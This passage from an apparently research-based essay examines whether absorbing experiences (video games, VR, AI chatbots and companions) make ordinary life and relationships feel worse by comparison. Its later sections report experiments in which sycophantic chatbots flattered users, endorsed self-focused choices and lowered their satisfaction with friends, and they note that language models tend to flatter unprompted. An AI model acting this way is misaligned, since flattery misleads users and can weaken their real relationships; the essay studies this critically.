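The 13 players without post-game depression had also been deeply involved, and many were just as attached to the characters. They differed mainly in finding the ending fulfilling or feeling that they had grown. One man quit drinking after Disco Elysium and became more honest about his emotions. If an outstanding experience were enough to make what follows feel worse, these players should have suffered too. However, most of them had played Disco Elysium, while many of the saddest accounts concerned The Walking Dead, where beloved characters can die. The difference may be due to the games as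 much as the players.

Klimczyk's accounts became the basis for a questionnaire. Janowicz and Klimczyk (2026), in *Post-game depression scale*, developed it with 373 players, 210 in a first study and 163 in a second. They began with 20 questions and kept 17, which they grouped into four subscales:

- **Game-related Ruminations:** intrusive thoughts about the game.
- **Challenging End of Experience:** sadness or emptiness because the story is over.
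- **Necessity of Repeating the Game:** an urge to play it again at once.
- **Media Anhedonia:** an inability to enjoy other games or media.

Media Anhedonia comes closest to measuring comparison harm because it is the only subscale about the value of anything other than the finished game. A player could think about the characters all day, cry over the ending and restart the game that evening, and still enjoy everything else as much as before. He would have a high total score but no comparison harm, so the total is the wrong measure of it.

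Even this subscale covers only part of the claim, since its questions are about media and not about friends, meals or walks. *Feeling empty after finishing a video game?* (Dolan, 2026) reports that players scored lowest on this subscale and highest on ruminations. People contrast similar things more, so a great game that does little to spoil the next game probably does even less to spoil a dinner with friends. This inference is rough because average scores on different subscales depend partly on how strongly the researchers worded the questions.

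Players with higher scores on the whole scale also had more symptoms of depression, lower well-being and a stronger general tendency to ruminate, or go over bad experiences again and again. Role-playing games, which let players shape a character through their choices, produced higher scores than other genres. But each participant answered only once, and Janowicz told Dolan that the cause could run in either direction. Klimczyk added that the term comes from players and doesn't refer to a clinical depressive episode.

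### Four explanations

The slump after a game or headset session could have at least four causes, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Explanation | When the feeling comes and goes | What makes it stronger | Ordinary things afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The senses readjusting | Starts when the headset comes off and fades within hours | A headset, a long session, lag between a movement and the picture | Strange, but not less valuable |
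| Grief at an ending | Starts when the story is over, and may last for weeks | Attachment to characters, an unsatisfying ending | Duller for a while, especially anything that recalls the loss |
| Contrast with daily life | Follows any outstanding session, whether or not the story has ended | A more exciting session, or a similar activity straight afterwards | Less enjoyable, mostly when they leave time to compare |
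| Existing depression | Was there before the session | More severe depression beforehand | As dull as they were before |

The evidence for sensory readjustment is the most direct. Road to VR's *Users Feeling ‘Stuck in Virtual Reality’ After Removing Their Headset* explains that the brain continually estimates where the body is, and that a headset slightly distorts this estimate. The picture may lag behind the head's movements, or the virtual arms may be longer than the real ones. The brain adjusts to these differences and has to readjust after the headset comes off. One early user played for two hours on a headset with severe lag, and when he took it off, the real world seemed to have "tracking" problems.

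Antonin Cheymol and Pedro Lopes of the University of Chicago measured an aftereffect of VR by secretly shifting the position of people's virtual hands, then asking them to point at things after leaving VR. People missed by up to seven centimeters. Road to VR notes that the researchers didn't ask about feelings of unreality, so a link between the shifted hands and those feelings remains a reasonable guess.

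Feelings of unreality can also occur without an exciting virtual world. In a pilot experiment, *Out-of-body experience in virtual reality induces acute dissociation*, 25 healthy people wore a headset connected to a camera in front of them, so that they saw themselves from outside. They were looking at the laboratory itself, so they couldn't have found it dull by comparison. Still, readjustment after wearing a headset can't explain months of emptiness after a story on a monitor, and it doesn't fit well with sadness that outlasts the physical symptoms.

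Grief fits the players' accounts better. In SWPS University's report on the scale, Janowicz describes post-game depression as a specific type of grief, like that felt after parting with a loved one or at the end of an important stage of life. Some users of AI companions grieve similarly when a chatbot changes. But grief is a poor explanation of van Schneider's case, and contrast a better one, because Tilt Brush has no plot or characters and he could have gone back to it the next morning.

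Existing depression could easily be mistaken for any of the other three. Suppose a man's mood is usually 4 out of 10. It rises to 8 while he plays for an evening, then returns to 4 when he stops. He will feel a steep drop and may blame the game, although he is no worse off than before he played. Aardema's study gave some sign that depressive feelings were connected with dissociation, and the correlations in Janowicz and Klimczyk's research would look much the same if depression came first.

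### Experiments that could tell them apart

Peckmann's trial and De Pisapia and colleagues' experiment kept the game the same and changed the display. That is a good way to find out what a headset adds, but it can't test whether ordinary life feels worse by contrast with an exciting game, because everybody played something exciting. Researchers could test both effects by randomly assigning people to a thrilling or a dull virtual world, and to a headset or a monitor, then asking everyone to do something ordinary, such as eat lunch or take a walk, and rate how much they enjoyed it and how real it felt.

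If the senses are readjusting, the walk should feel stranger after the headset, even when the virtual world was dull. If people are comparing the walk with the virtual world, they should enjoy the walk less after the thrilling world, even when they saw it on a monitor. The design would also detect both effects occurring together. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2, researchers need about 390 people on each side of a comparison, nearly ten times as many as Peckmann had.

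Testing for grief requires a different experiment, because players wouldn't mourn the end of a half-hour session. Researchers could recruit players who are about to reach the last chapter of a long game, and ask a random half to finish it now and the others to stop for a week. Contrast should affect both groups, since both would have just left the same absorbing world, while grief should affect mainly those who finished. Those who had to stop may simply be annoyed, so the researchers would need to ask about annoyance separately.

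In either experiment, people should rate their mood and their enjoyment of everyday activities for a week or two before they play. For the man whose mood went from 4 to 8 and back to 4, the earlier ratings would show that the game had left him where he started. If he fell to 3 and enjoyed his usual breakfast less than he had the week before, pre-existing depression would be a weaker explanation.

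### Leaving gradually

*Initial Recommendations for Virtual Reality in Mental Health Care* (Stone, Baker and colleagues, 2025) advises therapists who use VR not to end a session abruptly. It recommends telling the client when five minutes remain, so that they can finish a task and start thinking about the physical room. After taking off the headset, the client should look around, feel their feet on the floor and breathe slowly, and the therapist should ask how they feel.

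Stone and colleagues base their advice on research and their own practice, and three of the four have used VR with clients for 5 to 15 years. But they cite no trial that compares a gradual exit with an abrupt one. The advice is easy to follow and unlikely to hurt anyone, so therapists have little reason to wait for a trial. Whether it works probably depends on the cause of the problem. Touching real objects gives the senses accurate information, and it is what helped Vermeulen. A five-minute warning can't correct a misplaced sense of where one's hands are, and it doesn't make the virtual world less exciting. If the problem is the contrast between the two worlds, a slow exit might make it worse by giving the user time to compare them.

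For *The dream is collapsing*, Knibbe, Schjerlund and colleagues interviewed people about leaving four VR applications. Participants said they lost their bearings even when the virtual scene was simple, and they suggested ways to make the exit easier or more dramatic. *A Qualitative Post-Experience Method for Evaluating Changes in VR Presence Experience* (2019) found that people remembered the transition into VR as lasting about three times as long as the exit. Designers who want a gradual exit would therefore have to lengthen what is now a brief moment.

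Researchers could test this by adapting an experiment on entering VR. *Beyond the TV* (Kowada, Uranishi and colleagues, 2026) compared an abrupt cut with a gradual entry, in which the real room slowly disappeared and a virtual television drew the user into its world. Among 60 participants, the gradual entry raised users' sense of presence in the virtual world by about 0.38 points on a seven-point scale. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.00 to 0.75, so the true effect could be close to zero. To test exits, researchers could make the real room slowly reappear for a random half of users, then ask everyone about unreality and mood immediately afterwards and again that evening.

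## Using virtual worlds to escape ordinary life

Someone who feels flat after leaving a virtual world can go straight back in. Psychologists use "escapism" for any activity people take up to get away from their lives or feelings. A common worry about games and headsets is that this escape makes life outside worse and so gives people more reason to escape.

### A loop with four links

The usual account of this loop draws on self-determination theory. The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, who developed it, hold that people need autonomy (acting by their own choice), competence (doing things well) and relatedness (valuing other people and being valued by them). For example, a man may have no say in his job, get no better at it and eat lunch alone. In an online game, he chooses his own quests, improves every week and belongs to a team that misses him when he is away. As he spends more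 evenings playing, his work gets careless and his old friends stop calling, so his life outside the game satisfies him even less.

The loop differs from comparison harm because the man loses his friends rather than thinking less of them. Comparison harm could lead to the same loss, since a man who finds his friends dull will probably put less effort into keeping them.

The loop needs all four of its links, and each of them requires different evidence.

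| Link | Evidence it needs | What could look the same |
|---|---|---|
| A bad life leads to play | The same person plays more after bad days or months than after good ones | Unhappy people have more free time |
| Satisfying play leads to more play | Players return sooner, or stay longer, after satisfying sessions | Habit, or friends who log on at the same hour |
| Play takes effort from the rest of life | Records of what people gave up in order to play | Play replaces television |
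| Life then deteriorates | Friendships, work or satisfaction get worse after play increases, and not before | Losing a job causes both |

### Avoiding bad feelings and seeking good ones

People escape for different reasons, some of which seem unlikely to start the loop. The psychologist Frode Stenseng and his colleagues divide escapism into self-suppression, where people lose themselves in an activity to keep bad thoughts and feelings away, and self-expansion, where they do it to have good experiences. In the team's questionnaire, people rate how far they agree with statements such as "I try to suppress my problems" and "I open up for experiences that enrich my life".

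In *Running to get "lost"?*, Stenseng, Steinsholt and colleagues (2023) gave the questionnaire to 227 recreational runners. Life satisfaction had a correlation of −0.38 with self-suppression and 0.17 with self-expansion. Runners who scored high on self-suppression also showed more signs of exercise dependence, such as being unable to cut down. But they didn't run more than the others (the correlation with weekly hours was 0.02), so the time a person spends on an activity may be a poor guide to whether it is a harmful escape.

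Hygen, Stenseng and Falch-Madsen (2021) tested the same distinction on 126 dedicated gamers and 191 students who watched streamed entertainment. In *Are There Two Types of Escapism?*, they report that self-expansion was associated with positive outcomes from gaming, while self-suppression overlapped substantially with symptoms of gaming disorder, in which people lose control over their play and continue despite harm.

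Newer results support only part of this. *Post-gaming return to reality* (Strojny and Strojny, 2026) surveyed 259 Polish gamers with an average age of 41, and 193 first-year university students who played. Self-suppression correlated with symptoms of gaming disorder in both groups (0.40 and 0.45). The supposed benefits of self-expansion were less consistent. It correlated with vitality, a feeling of energy and aliveness, among the older gamers (0.36) but barely among the students (0.09).

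Each of these surveys questioned people only once, so self-suppression may correlate with unhappiness only because unhappy people have more troubles to forget. The two types also overlap. Their correlation was 0.52 among the older Polish gamers, so many people who played to forget also played to enrich their lives. *Problematic gaming, social withdrawal, and Escapism* (Giardina, 2024) instead proposes a continuum from relaxation to dissociation. A continuum fits the overlap better, but it makes it harder to say where escapism becomes a problem.

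Strojny and Strojny also created a scale that measures how easily people let go of a game when they stop playing and how eagerly they take up other things, with statements such as "I gladly switch to other activities". The questions about taking up other things come close to measuring comparison harm, because a player who now finds ordinary activities dull should score low on them. Players who scored higher on these questions tended to have more vitality, with correlations of 0.50 in the first group and 0.32 in the second. But energetic people may start things more eagerly whether or not they have been playing. The questions about letting go of the game overlap heavily with symptoms of gaming disorder, so they add less information.

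### Do people play more after a bad day?

*All BANG, little buck* (Ballou, Földes and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test of the loop so far. The researchers asked 555 American gamers aged 18 to 40 to fill in a short survey every day for 30 days, between October 2024 and August 2025. Participants reported how well the past day, and their latest gaming session, had met their needs for autonomy, competence and relatedness. Their Xbox, Steam and Nintendo accounts recorded when they played, which averaged about 18 hours a week.

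People weren't more likely to play after a bad day, as we would expect them to be if they played to make up for it. When a person's frustration was one point above their own average on a seven-point scale, the estimated chance that they would play in the next 24 hours fell slightly, from about 50% to 48%. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the loop would require an increase. A more satisfying gaming session didn't make play the next day noticeably more likely either.

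Ballou and colleagues found much the same in records from 8,969 players of PowerWash Simulator, a game about cleaning things with a pressure washer. A player whose satisfaction with a session rose from the bottom of a ten-point scale to the top would play only about six minutes longer and come back about four hours sooner. Most people's satisfaction varied by less than a point between sessions, so the practical effect is close to nothing. Relief during play also seems modest. In *Affective Uplift During Video Game Play*, Vuorre, Ballou and colleagues found that players' moods improved by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1 between the start of a session of the same game and later in it.

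To study displacement, the diary researchers asked people what they would have done if they hadn't played. In 40% of 14,041 answers, people named something important, such as sleep, exercise, work, study or seeing other people. On those days, they rated their lives only 0.06 points lower on the seven-point scale. Social plans came up in 302 answers, but the categories add up to less than the reported total, so the true number may be higher. People can't really know what they would have done, and Ballou and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has obvious flaws.

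The diaries also covered only a month. Most people with jobs play in the evening whatever kind of day they have had, and a man who retreats into a game after a divorce may do so over a year. The analysis excluded people who answered fewer than half of the surveys, and those in serious difficulty may well have stopped answering. The results are therefore evidence against a loop that works from day to day, but much weaker evidence against a slower one.

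### Recorded playing time and well-being

Researchers at the Oxford Internet Institute have also used recorded playing time to study longer periods. Records matter because people are bad at estimating how much they play. In the diary study, players' estimates had a correlation of only 0.28 with the logs.

Johannes, Vuorre and Przybylski (2021), in *Video game play is positively correlated with well-being*, obtained logs for two games, Plants vs. Zombies: Battle for Neighborville and Animal Crossing: New Horizons. People who played more felt slightly better, but this may be because happier people play more, or because people with more free time both play more and feel better.

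In *Time spent playing video games is unlikely to impact well-being*, Vuorre, Johannes and colleagues (2022) used six weeks of logs from seven publishers to track 38,935 players, who also answered up to three surveys, two weeks apart. The researchers compared each player's responses over time to see whether playing more than usual in one fortnight was followed by higher or lower life satisfaction or a better or worse mood in the next. An extra hour a day changed life satisfaction by an estimated −0.04 points on a scale from 0 to 10, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.09. The effect on mood was similarly tiny. Changes in life satisfaction also had practically no effect on later play.

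These two estimates allow a rough calculation of the whole loop's effect. If a one-point fall in life satisfaction leads someone to play A extra hours a day, and each extra hour lowers satisfaction by B points, the first fall causes a second of AB points, which causes a third of (AB)² points, and so on. The falls add up to 1 / (1 − AB) points, or grow without limit if AB reaches 1. At the most pessimistic ends of Vuorre and colleagues' intervals, A is 0.01 and B is 0.15, so AB is 0.0015 and a one-point fall grows to 1.0015 points.

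So the average player isn't in a spiral, if the estimates are right. A few people still might be, but the study was poorly suited to finding them. At most 3% of invited players took part, and those who dropped out were less satisfied with their lives than those who stayed. The typical person's playing time also varied by only about half an hour, so the results are weak evidence about someone who goes from one hour a day to eight.

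Ballou, Vuorre and colleagues (2025), in *Perceived value of video games, but not hours played, predicts mental well-being*, used Nintendo's records for 703 American adults to compare well-being with playing time over periods from one hour to a year. They found no relation between the two and thought it unlikely that play has meaningful effects lasting more than two hours. However, over half of the participants hadn't played any of the recorded games in the two weeks before the survey, and the estimates were too uncertain to rule out an effect large enough to matter.

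Both studies suggest that how people play matters more than how long they play. In Vuorre and colleagues' study, people who played because they enjoyed it were later somewhat more satisfied with their lives. Those who felt they had to play tended to be less satisfied later, though this result was uncertain. In the Nintendo study, people who thought that gaming supported their work, routines and social lives had higher well-being. But people who are already depressed may see their gaming more negatively, along with everything else, so the Nintendo finding is weak evidence about causes.

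### Games and young men's working hours

A fall in working hours would be one sign that people are moving effort from ordinary life into games. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2020), in *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, looked for such a fall in the American Time Use Survey, which records in detail how people spent a day. Between 2004–07 and 2014–17, men aged 21 to 30 worked less and spent 60% more time, or 2.7 more hours a week, on games and other recreational computing.

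A man who loses his job has more time to play, so heavy gaming may be a result of not working rather than a cause. To separate the two, Aguiar and colleagues estimated how people use extra free time when they get it for reasons unrelated to games, such as a recession that hits some states and industries harder than others. Among young men, 1% more leisure went with about 2.5% more recreational computing. The economists call an activity a leisure luxury if time spent on it grows by a larger percentage than total leisure does. In their model, the percentage increase in an activity for each 1% increase in leisure is β = η / η̄, where η is higher for activities that stay enjoyable as the hours add up, and η̄ is the time-weighted average of η across all leisure activities.

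Aguiar and colleagues estimate that young men's extra free time explains 22 percentage points of the 60% increase, and they attribute the other 38 points to better games and computers. They calculate that these improvements reduced young men's working hours by 2.2%, or about 50 minutes a week, which is nearly half of the decline recorded in the diaries.

The 38 points remain after the model accounts for free time, so they include anything else that made computers more attractive to young men. If a man's friends moved their evenings online and he followed them, the model would count that as better technology. Quartz similarly objected in *Young men are working a lot less* that some gaming is a modern way of seeing friends. The Manhattan Institute's *More Gaming Doesn't Mean Less Work* found, using figures from an earlier draft, that young men without jobs had increased their gaming by 2.5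 hours a week but their job hunting and education by 4.7 hours. Their gaming seems to have replaced other leisure more than it replaced efforts to find work.

Even if the 2.2% is correct, it doesn't show that these men came to dislike their jobs. A person can like his job as much as before and still work fewer hours because he has found something better to do. Thibaut and Kelley drew the same distinction for relationships, between what satisfies a person and what makes him leave. According to Quartz, young men's overall satisfaction rose during the period. Erik Hurst, one of the economists, worried about what would happen when men with little work experience reached their thirties and forties. Chicago Booth's *Video Killed the Radio Star* reports that 67% of young men without jobs lived with a parent or close relative in 2015, up from 46% in 2000. The harm could therefore build so slowly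 that a man feels fine for ten years before he notices it. The model can't test this, because it assumes that playing today doesn't change how much a person wants to play tomorrow.

### Lockdown, illness and isolation

During the lockdowns of spring 2020, many people turned to virtual worlds. Siani and Marley (2021), in *Impact of the recreational use of virtual reality*, surveyed 646 people in 47 countries between May 26 and June 7 of that year. Most of those with a headset said they were using it more than before and that it was good for their mental health. But Siani and Marley recruited largely from online groups for VR enthusiasts and had no comparison group, so favorable answers were likely.

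Players of augmented reality games, which add virtual objects to a view of the player's real surroundings, gave similar answers about video games. In *COVID-19 as ‘Game Changer’ for the Physical Activity and Mental Well-Being*, 77% of 1,427 players said games had helped their mental health during lockdown, and 2% said games had harmed it. About half of those who felt a benefit mentioned escape or distraction. One 34-year-old woman said she could concentrate on a game "instead of obsessively checking the news". That might count as self-suppression on Stenseng's questionnaire, but it seems a sensible thing to do during a pandemic.

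Lockdown also removed most of the activities that play could displace, such as parties. These surveys therefore reveal little about people who escape into virtual worlds when they could be seeing friends, but they are a fair guide to what virtual worlds can do for people who can't go out in normal times.

For such people, the third link of the loop is often missing. A woman whose illness keeps her in bed may give up only an afternoon of television to meet friends in VR. *The Role of Virtual Reality in Chronic Pain and Loneliness*, a review of earlier research, describes VR as a way to distract people from pain and give those with limited mobility more company. *Virtual Reality Applications in Medicine During the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that patients recovering from COVID-19 in intensive care liked guided meditation and virtual nature scenes, and felt these helped them cope with isolation.

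In a randomized trial called Thrive, older adults with cognitive impairments met their adult children either in a shared virtual world or by video call. According to *The effects of virtual reality and video conferencing*, both improved the parents' well-being and strengthened family ties, but VR did more to bring back shared memories and get the parents talking and moving. This is nearly the opposite of the loop, since the virtual world gave parents and children more time together.

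### From games to headsets and generated worlds

Most of the evidence on playing time comes from ordinary screens. A recent survey gives some reason to doubt that headsets might strengthen the pull of a virtual world by making it feel like a real place. Chen, Bellucci and Jacucci (2026), in *Social, Spatial, and Self-Presence as Predictors of Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction*, surveyed 301 users of social VR, in which people meet as avatars on platforms such as VRChat. Users who felt more strongly that other people were there with them also reported more autonomy, competence and relatedness. Those who identified more with their avatars reported more competence and relatedness. The feeling of being inside the virtual place was not related to these needs after the researchers accounted for users' sense of being with others and identification with their avatars.

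The survey can't show what causes what, and it included only people who already used social VR. But if company is what satisfies people's needs, a headset adds less than its realism suggests, and findings about online games should apply fairly well to social VR. Findings about averages probably apply better than those about extreme users. Many people still feel sick if they wear a headset for long, which limits how much of their lives they can spend in one, though lighter and better headsets would let them spend more.

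Findings about games are a poorer guide to AI-generated worlds. A commercial game has to suit millions of people, so every player finds parts of it dull or frustrating. A world that adapted to one person could leave those parts out. It also needn't end, whereas finishing a game, though sometimes unpleasant, sends players back to other things. Most importantly, software could provide the company that players now get from each other. Online teammates can become friends outside the game, and they complain when someone lets them down. A player who gets the same feeling of belonging from generated characters gains no friends. But winning may mean less to him when nobody else sees it, and he may get bored sooner than he would with a team.

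## AI that understands without effort, and satisfaction with other people

A friend usually has to work to understand a man's problem. She has to ask questions, and she may misread his answers or decide that he is in the wrong. A sycophantic chatbot can make him feel understood within a minute, whatever he has done. If he gets used to that, his friend may start to seem slow and critical.

For *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in five studies with 3,075 American adults between January and April 2026. They preregistered their hypotheses and methods for all five.

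Every chatbot in the studies ran on the same model, a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but with different instructions. The sycophantic version agreed with users and supported their views. The neutral version stayed impartial and offered several perspectives. Language models tend to flatter people even when not instructed to, so the researchers ran the neutral version's replies through the model again to remove any leftover praise or agreement. Two of the studies added a challenging version, which questioned users' views and gave counterarguments.

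### What people want from friends, and what they get from a flattering chatbot

The first study measured what people hope to get from a conversation about a personal problem. The 228 participants each described a situation they wanted advice on. Half then rated how important it would be to receive four kinds of support from someone close to them, and the others rated how important it would be to receive the same kinds from an AI. In the second study, 391 people discussed a problem of their own with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then rated the support they had received.

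| Kind of support | Wanted more from a close person than from an AI (d) | Received more from the sycophantic AI than from the neutral one (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional (understanding and care) | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Esteem (validation, recognition of strengths) | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Certainty (confidence about what to do next) | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Information (practical advice, new perspectives) | −0.04 | 0.07 |

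People look to friends and family mainly for care and validation. The sycophantic chatbot provided more of both than the neutral one, but its practical advice was no better. The experiments with potato chips suggested that people contrast similar things more readily than different ones, so people are more likely to compare a chatbot with their friends and family if it offers sympathy than if it only supplies facts, as a search engine does.

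But the second column compares two chatbots, so it doesn't show that the sycophantic one gave as much care as a friend would have.

### Expecting a friend to be hard work

In the third study, 592 people named the friend, relative or partner they would normally ask for advice on a problem. They discussed the problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral chatbot, then predicted how a conversation about it with that person would go. Those who had used the sycophantic version expected to need more effort to make the person understand (d = 0.18, p = 0.03). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (d = 0.26, p = 0.002). Both effects were somewhat larger for friends and relatives than for romantic partners.

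The expected effort fits a contrast effect, but it is weak evidence that friends really seem harder to talk to. The p-value is close to the usual cutoff of 0.05, and nobody went on to have the conversation. As with the potato chips, people may predict a contrast that they wouldn't feel, and someone who expects his brother to be slow to understand may find that he understands at once. The same weakness affects any experiment in which people imagine living with a future companion, such as one that reads their emotions or appears beside them through augmented reality glasses. Their answers show how they expect such a companion to affect their friendships, and the actual effect may be quite different.

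A wrong prediction can still stop someone from calling his brother. Feeling that he has already talked enough can also stop him, even without any comparison. A man who has talked through his troubles with a good friend may not want to repeat them to his brother either.

### Three weeks of agreement

The fourth study is the most important because it followed people long enough to see whether their view of real conversations changed. Ibrahim and colleagues randomly divided 1,364 people, chosen to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity, into four groups. Three groups used the sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots respectively, and the fourth used none. The chatbot users had 12 conversations over three weeks, of 7 to 20 turns each, about personal matters such as relationships, career decisions and habits. The chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations. Participants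 didn't know which version they had, so they couldn't easily adjust their answers to fit what the researchers expected.

People who used the sycophantic chatbot rated their satisfaction with real-world social interactions at 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 for people who used the neutral one. The table includes this result and the other main differences between the two groups.

| Sycophantic group compared with neutral group | d | p |
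|---|---|---|
| Less satisfied with real-world social interactions | 0.20 | 0.022 |
| Smaller preference for close people over the AI as a source of advice | 0.19 | 0.034 |
| Smaller gap between feeling understood by people and by the AI | 0.25 | below 0.001 |
| Time spent with other people | −0.03 | 0.719 |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | 0.295 |
| Intellectual humility (readiness to admit one might be wrong) | 0.01 | 0.861 |
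| Rating oneself above the people in one's life | 0.11 | 0.080 |

The experiment that comes closest to measuring harm from comparison directly found that people were less satisfied with their social interactions but spent about as much time with others. Their general mood didn't differ between the groups.

The difference is small, equivalent to about one person in five answering one point lower and the rest not changing. It is also uncertain: if the four groups were about equal, at some 340 people each, the 95% interval around d runs from roughly 0.05 to 0.35. Ibrahim and colleagues divided the difference by the spread of people's averages over several weeks. Averages vary less than single answers, so the usual method would probably give a slightly smaller d.

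Ibrahim and colleagues conclude that sycophancy can affect even the median user, because the effects weren't concentrated among people with weak social networks, agreeable personalities or high trust in AI. But in the three-week trial, they report those checks for the primary outcomes, which didn't include satisfaction with social interactions. The drop in satisfaction might still come from a minority of users.

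The change in where people turned for advice appeared early and lasted all three weeks. By the end, people were nearly as inclined to ask the sycophantic chatbot as to ask friends and family. By the study's estimates, feeling understood by the AI explained 59% of the difference from the neutral group, finding the conversations helpful explained 48%, and feeling good explained 34%. These add up to more than 100% because people who feel understood also tend to find a conversation helpful and enjoy it. Because of this overlap, the percentages can't show which mattered most.

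### A higher standard, or worse evenings?

Participants with the sycophantic chatbot became less satisfied with their friends even though they saw them just as often. In Thibaut and Kelley's terms, their comparison level may have risen. They didn't feel significantly less understood by other people than the neutral group did, so they seem to have been getting about as much from their friends. But the chatbot made them feel almost as well understood as other people did. The gap in favor of other people was only 0.13 points, compared with 0.56 in the neutral group.

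Ibrahim and colleagues tested this explanation with a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. The sycophantic chatbot narrowed the gap by 0.43 points. Their result implies that, among people with the same kind of chatbot, each additional point of gap was associated with about 0.18 points more satisfaction. Multiplying the two gives 0.08 points, or 41% of the total fall of 0.19. How understood people felt by the AI did not explain the fall on its own. The fall seemed to depend on how close the AI came to the people in someone's life, as a comparison account would predict. On that account, the same chatbot should do more harm to people whose friends understand them only slightly better than it does.

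This is less conclusive than it looks, because the gap includes people's ratings of their friends. Suppose nobody makes any comparison, and satisfaction depends only on friends. Anna rates her friends' understanding at 6 and Ben rates his friends' at 4, and both rate the neutral chatbot at 4. Anna has the larger gap, and she is also more satisfied, simply because she has better friends. Now give both of them a sycophantic chatbot that they rate at 5. Their gaps shrink by a point and their satisfaction stays the same. But a mediation analysis of many people like Anna and Ben would still report that the smaller gap had lowered satisfaction, because people with smaller gaps are less satisfied on average. (It would also report an opposite effect by some other route, which would cancel this one out.)

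The AI's rating alone is no better a guide, because some people rate everyone highly, including their chatbot and their friends. That could hide a real effect of the AI making other people seem worse by comparison. A better test would take people who feel equally understood by their friends and check whether those who feel more understood by the AI are less satisfied with other people. Ibrahim and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could run this test.

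The gap also leaves more than half of the fall unexplained. This remainder was not statistically significant (p = 0.13), but that doesn't mean it was zero. The evidence for the fall is stronger than the evidence for the explanation, because people were randomly assigned a chatbot but the size of their gap was not random.

One rival explanation is that users think worse of the other person in a quarrel when a chatbot takes their side. Ibrahim and colleagues examined this in an additional experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, users of the sycophantic version blamed the other person no more than users of the neutral one, and they were just as willing to consider that person's point of view. This explanation therefore looks less likely, though twelve conversations might have more effect than one.

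Another possibility is that people's social lives really did get worse. The researchers had written the conversation topics around choices of doubtful wisdom, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The sycophantic chatbot's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of others, and people who received it felt more inclined to act on it. For example, a man might tell the chatbot that he is thinking of refusing to help his brother move house. If it tells him he is right to put himself first and he refuses, their next dinner may be tense. He might then report a less satisfying social life because of that dinner, even if his standard for other people hasn't changed.

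An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by having people talk to a warm, flattering chatbot about things that don't call for a decision, such as a good day at work or worry about a parent's illness. These conversations should still make people less satisfied if the cause is rising standards, but the effect should mostly disappear if the cause is following bad advice.

### Compared with a neutral chatbot, not with none

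The choice of topics also makes it hard to apply the result to ordinary use. Ibrahim and colleagues chose topics on which the sycophantic and neutral versions would respond differently, which makes sense for testing whether sycophancy can do harm. But most people don't ask a chatbot to approve questionable plans four times a week. Someone who mainly asks for recipes would probably notice less difference between the two versions. On the other hand, a person in love with an AI companion may talk to it for hours a day, and three weeks is a short time by comparison.

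Satisfaction with social interactions was a planned exploratory measure, not one of the trial's four main outcomes. The researchers also measured humility, mood, certainty and several kinds of self-rating, among other things, and the more outcomes they measure, the more likely it is that one will differ by chance. They corrected the p-value for comparing the sycophantic group with several others, but not for the number of outcomes. A second trial should make satisfaction its main outcome.

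The biggest limitation is the comparison group. Measuring comparison harm requires people who don't use the system, but the averages of 5.51 and 5.70 both come from chatbot users. The no-AI group has no matching average because it answered only the first and last surveys, and the trial tracked social satisfaction in the surveys between them. The sycophantic chatbot may have lowered satisfaction, or it may have had no effect while the neutral one raised satisfaction by helping people see their quarrels from both sides. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied in either case, but someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all needs to know which explanation is correct.

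Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely and saw more people than those who gave them up for a day. Most of them had used AI for work and other practical tasks, and without it they asked people for help. This suggests that AI had replaced contact with other people more than it had made them seem worse by comparison.

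### Most people choose the chatbot that agrees

People in the trial were not given a choice of chatbot, so the trial doesn't show whether they would have picked the sycophantic one. In the fifth study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three versions, in random order and without labels, then said which they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected from an even split.

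Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who preferred the challenging version tended to value its objectivity. Many users therefore picked a chatbot because they wanted to feel understood, not simply because they mistook flattery for good advice.

Three turns of conversation are a weak basis for predicting people's habits, and flattery might become tiresome after a month. But in the three-week trial, people with the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it began every conversation with no information about them. This feeling started stronger and grew faster than in the neutral group.

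### Higher standards for partners

The trial measured satisfaction with social life in general, while the interviews better show what people compare when the AI is a romantic partner, and why the comparison sometimes helps them. In Chen and Hiniker's study, a 20-year-old woman said that her former boyfriend "would not listen at all". She then found that a Character.AI companion listened and comforted her, which changed what she looked for in a partner. She deleted the app after about two months, when she was spending more time with friends and no longer needed a distraction from the breakup.

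A 24-year-old man had been with a girlfriend who didn't like him talking to anyone. When he began a relationship with ChatGPT, its encouragement confused him at first because he wasn't used to it. He came to see it as a healthier way to treat someone, and he thinks the experience prepared him to be a better boyfriend. The AI gave him a standard for relationships that many people could meet.

Others came away with standards that hardly anybody could meet. A 22-year-old man who had designed his own companion found himself wishing for a partner who was "a little more obedient" and accepted him as unconditionally as the AI did. He knew this was unrealistic but wished for it anyway, so people may hold on to a standard even when they know it is unfair.

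One 21-year-old woman learned both kinds of lesson from the same character, a possessive millionaire whom another user had based on a figure in a novel. She learned from him to avoid possessive men, but his mansion and sports car also made her think for a while that millionaires were easy to find.

An AI companion can raise people's standards without making them more demanding. A 20-year-old woman said her companion was close to her ideal and that probably nobody in her life could match him. She concluded that she could accept any marriage her family arranged, even a loveless one, because she had already experienced an ideal relationship. She would look easy to please on a questionnaire about what she expects from a husband, even though her AI has made ordinary men seem much less appealing.

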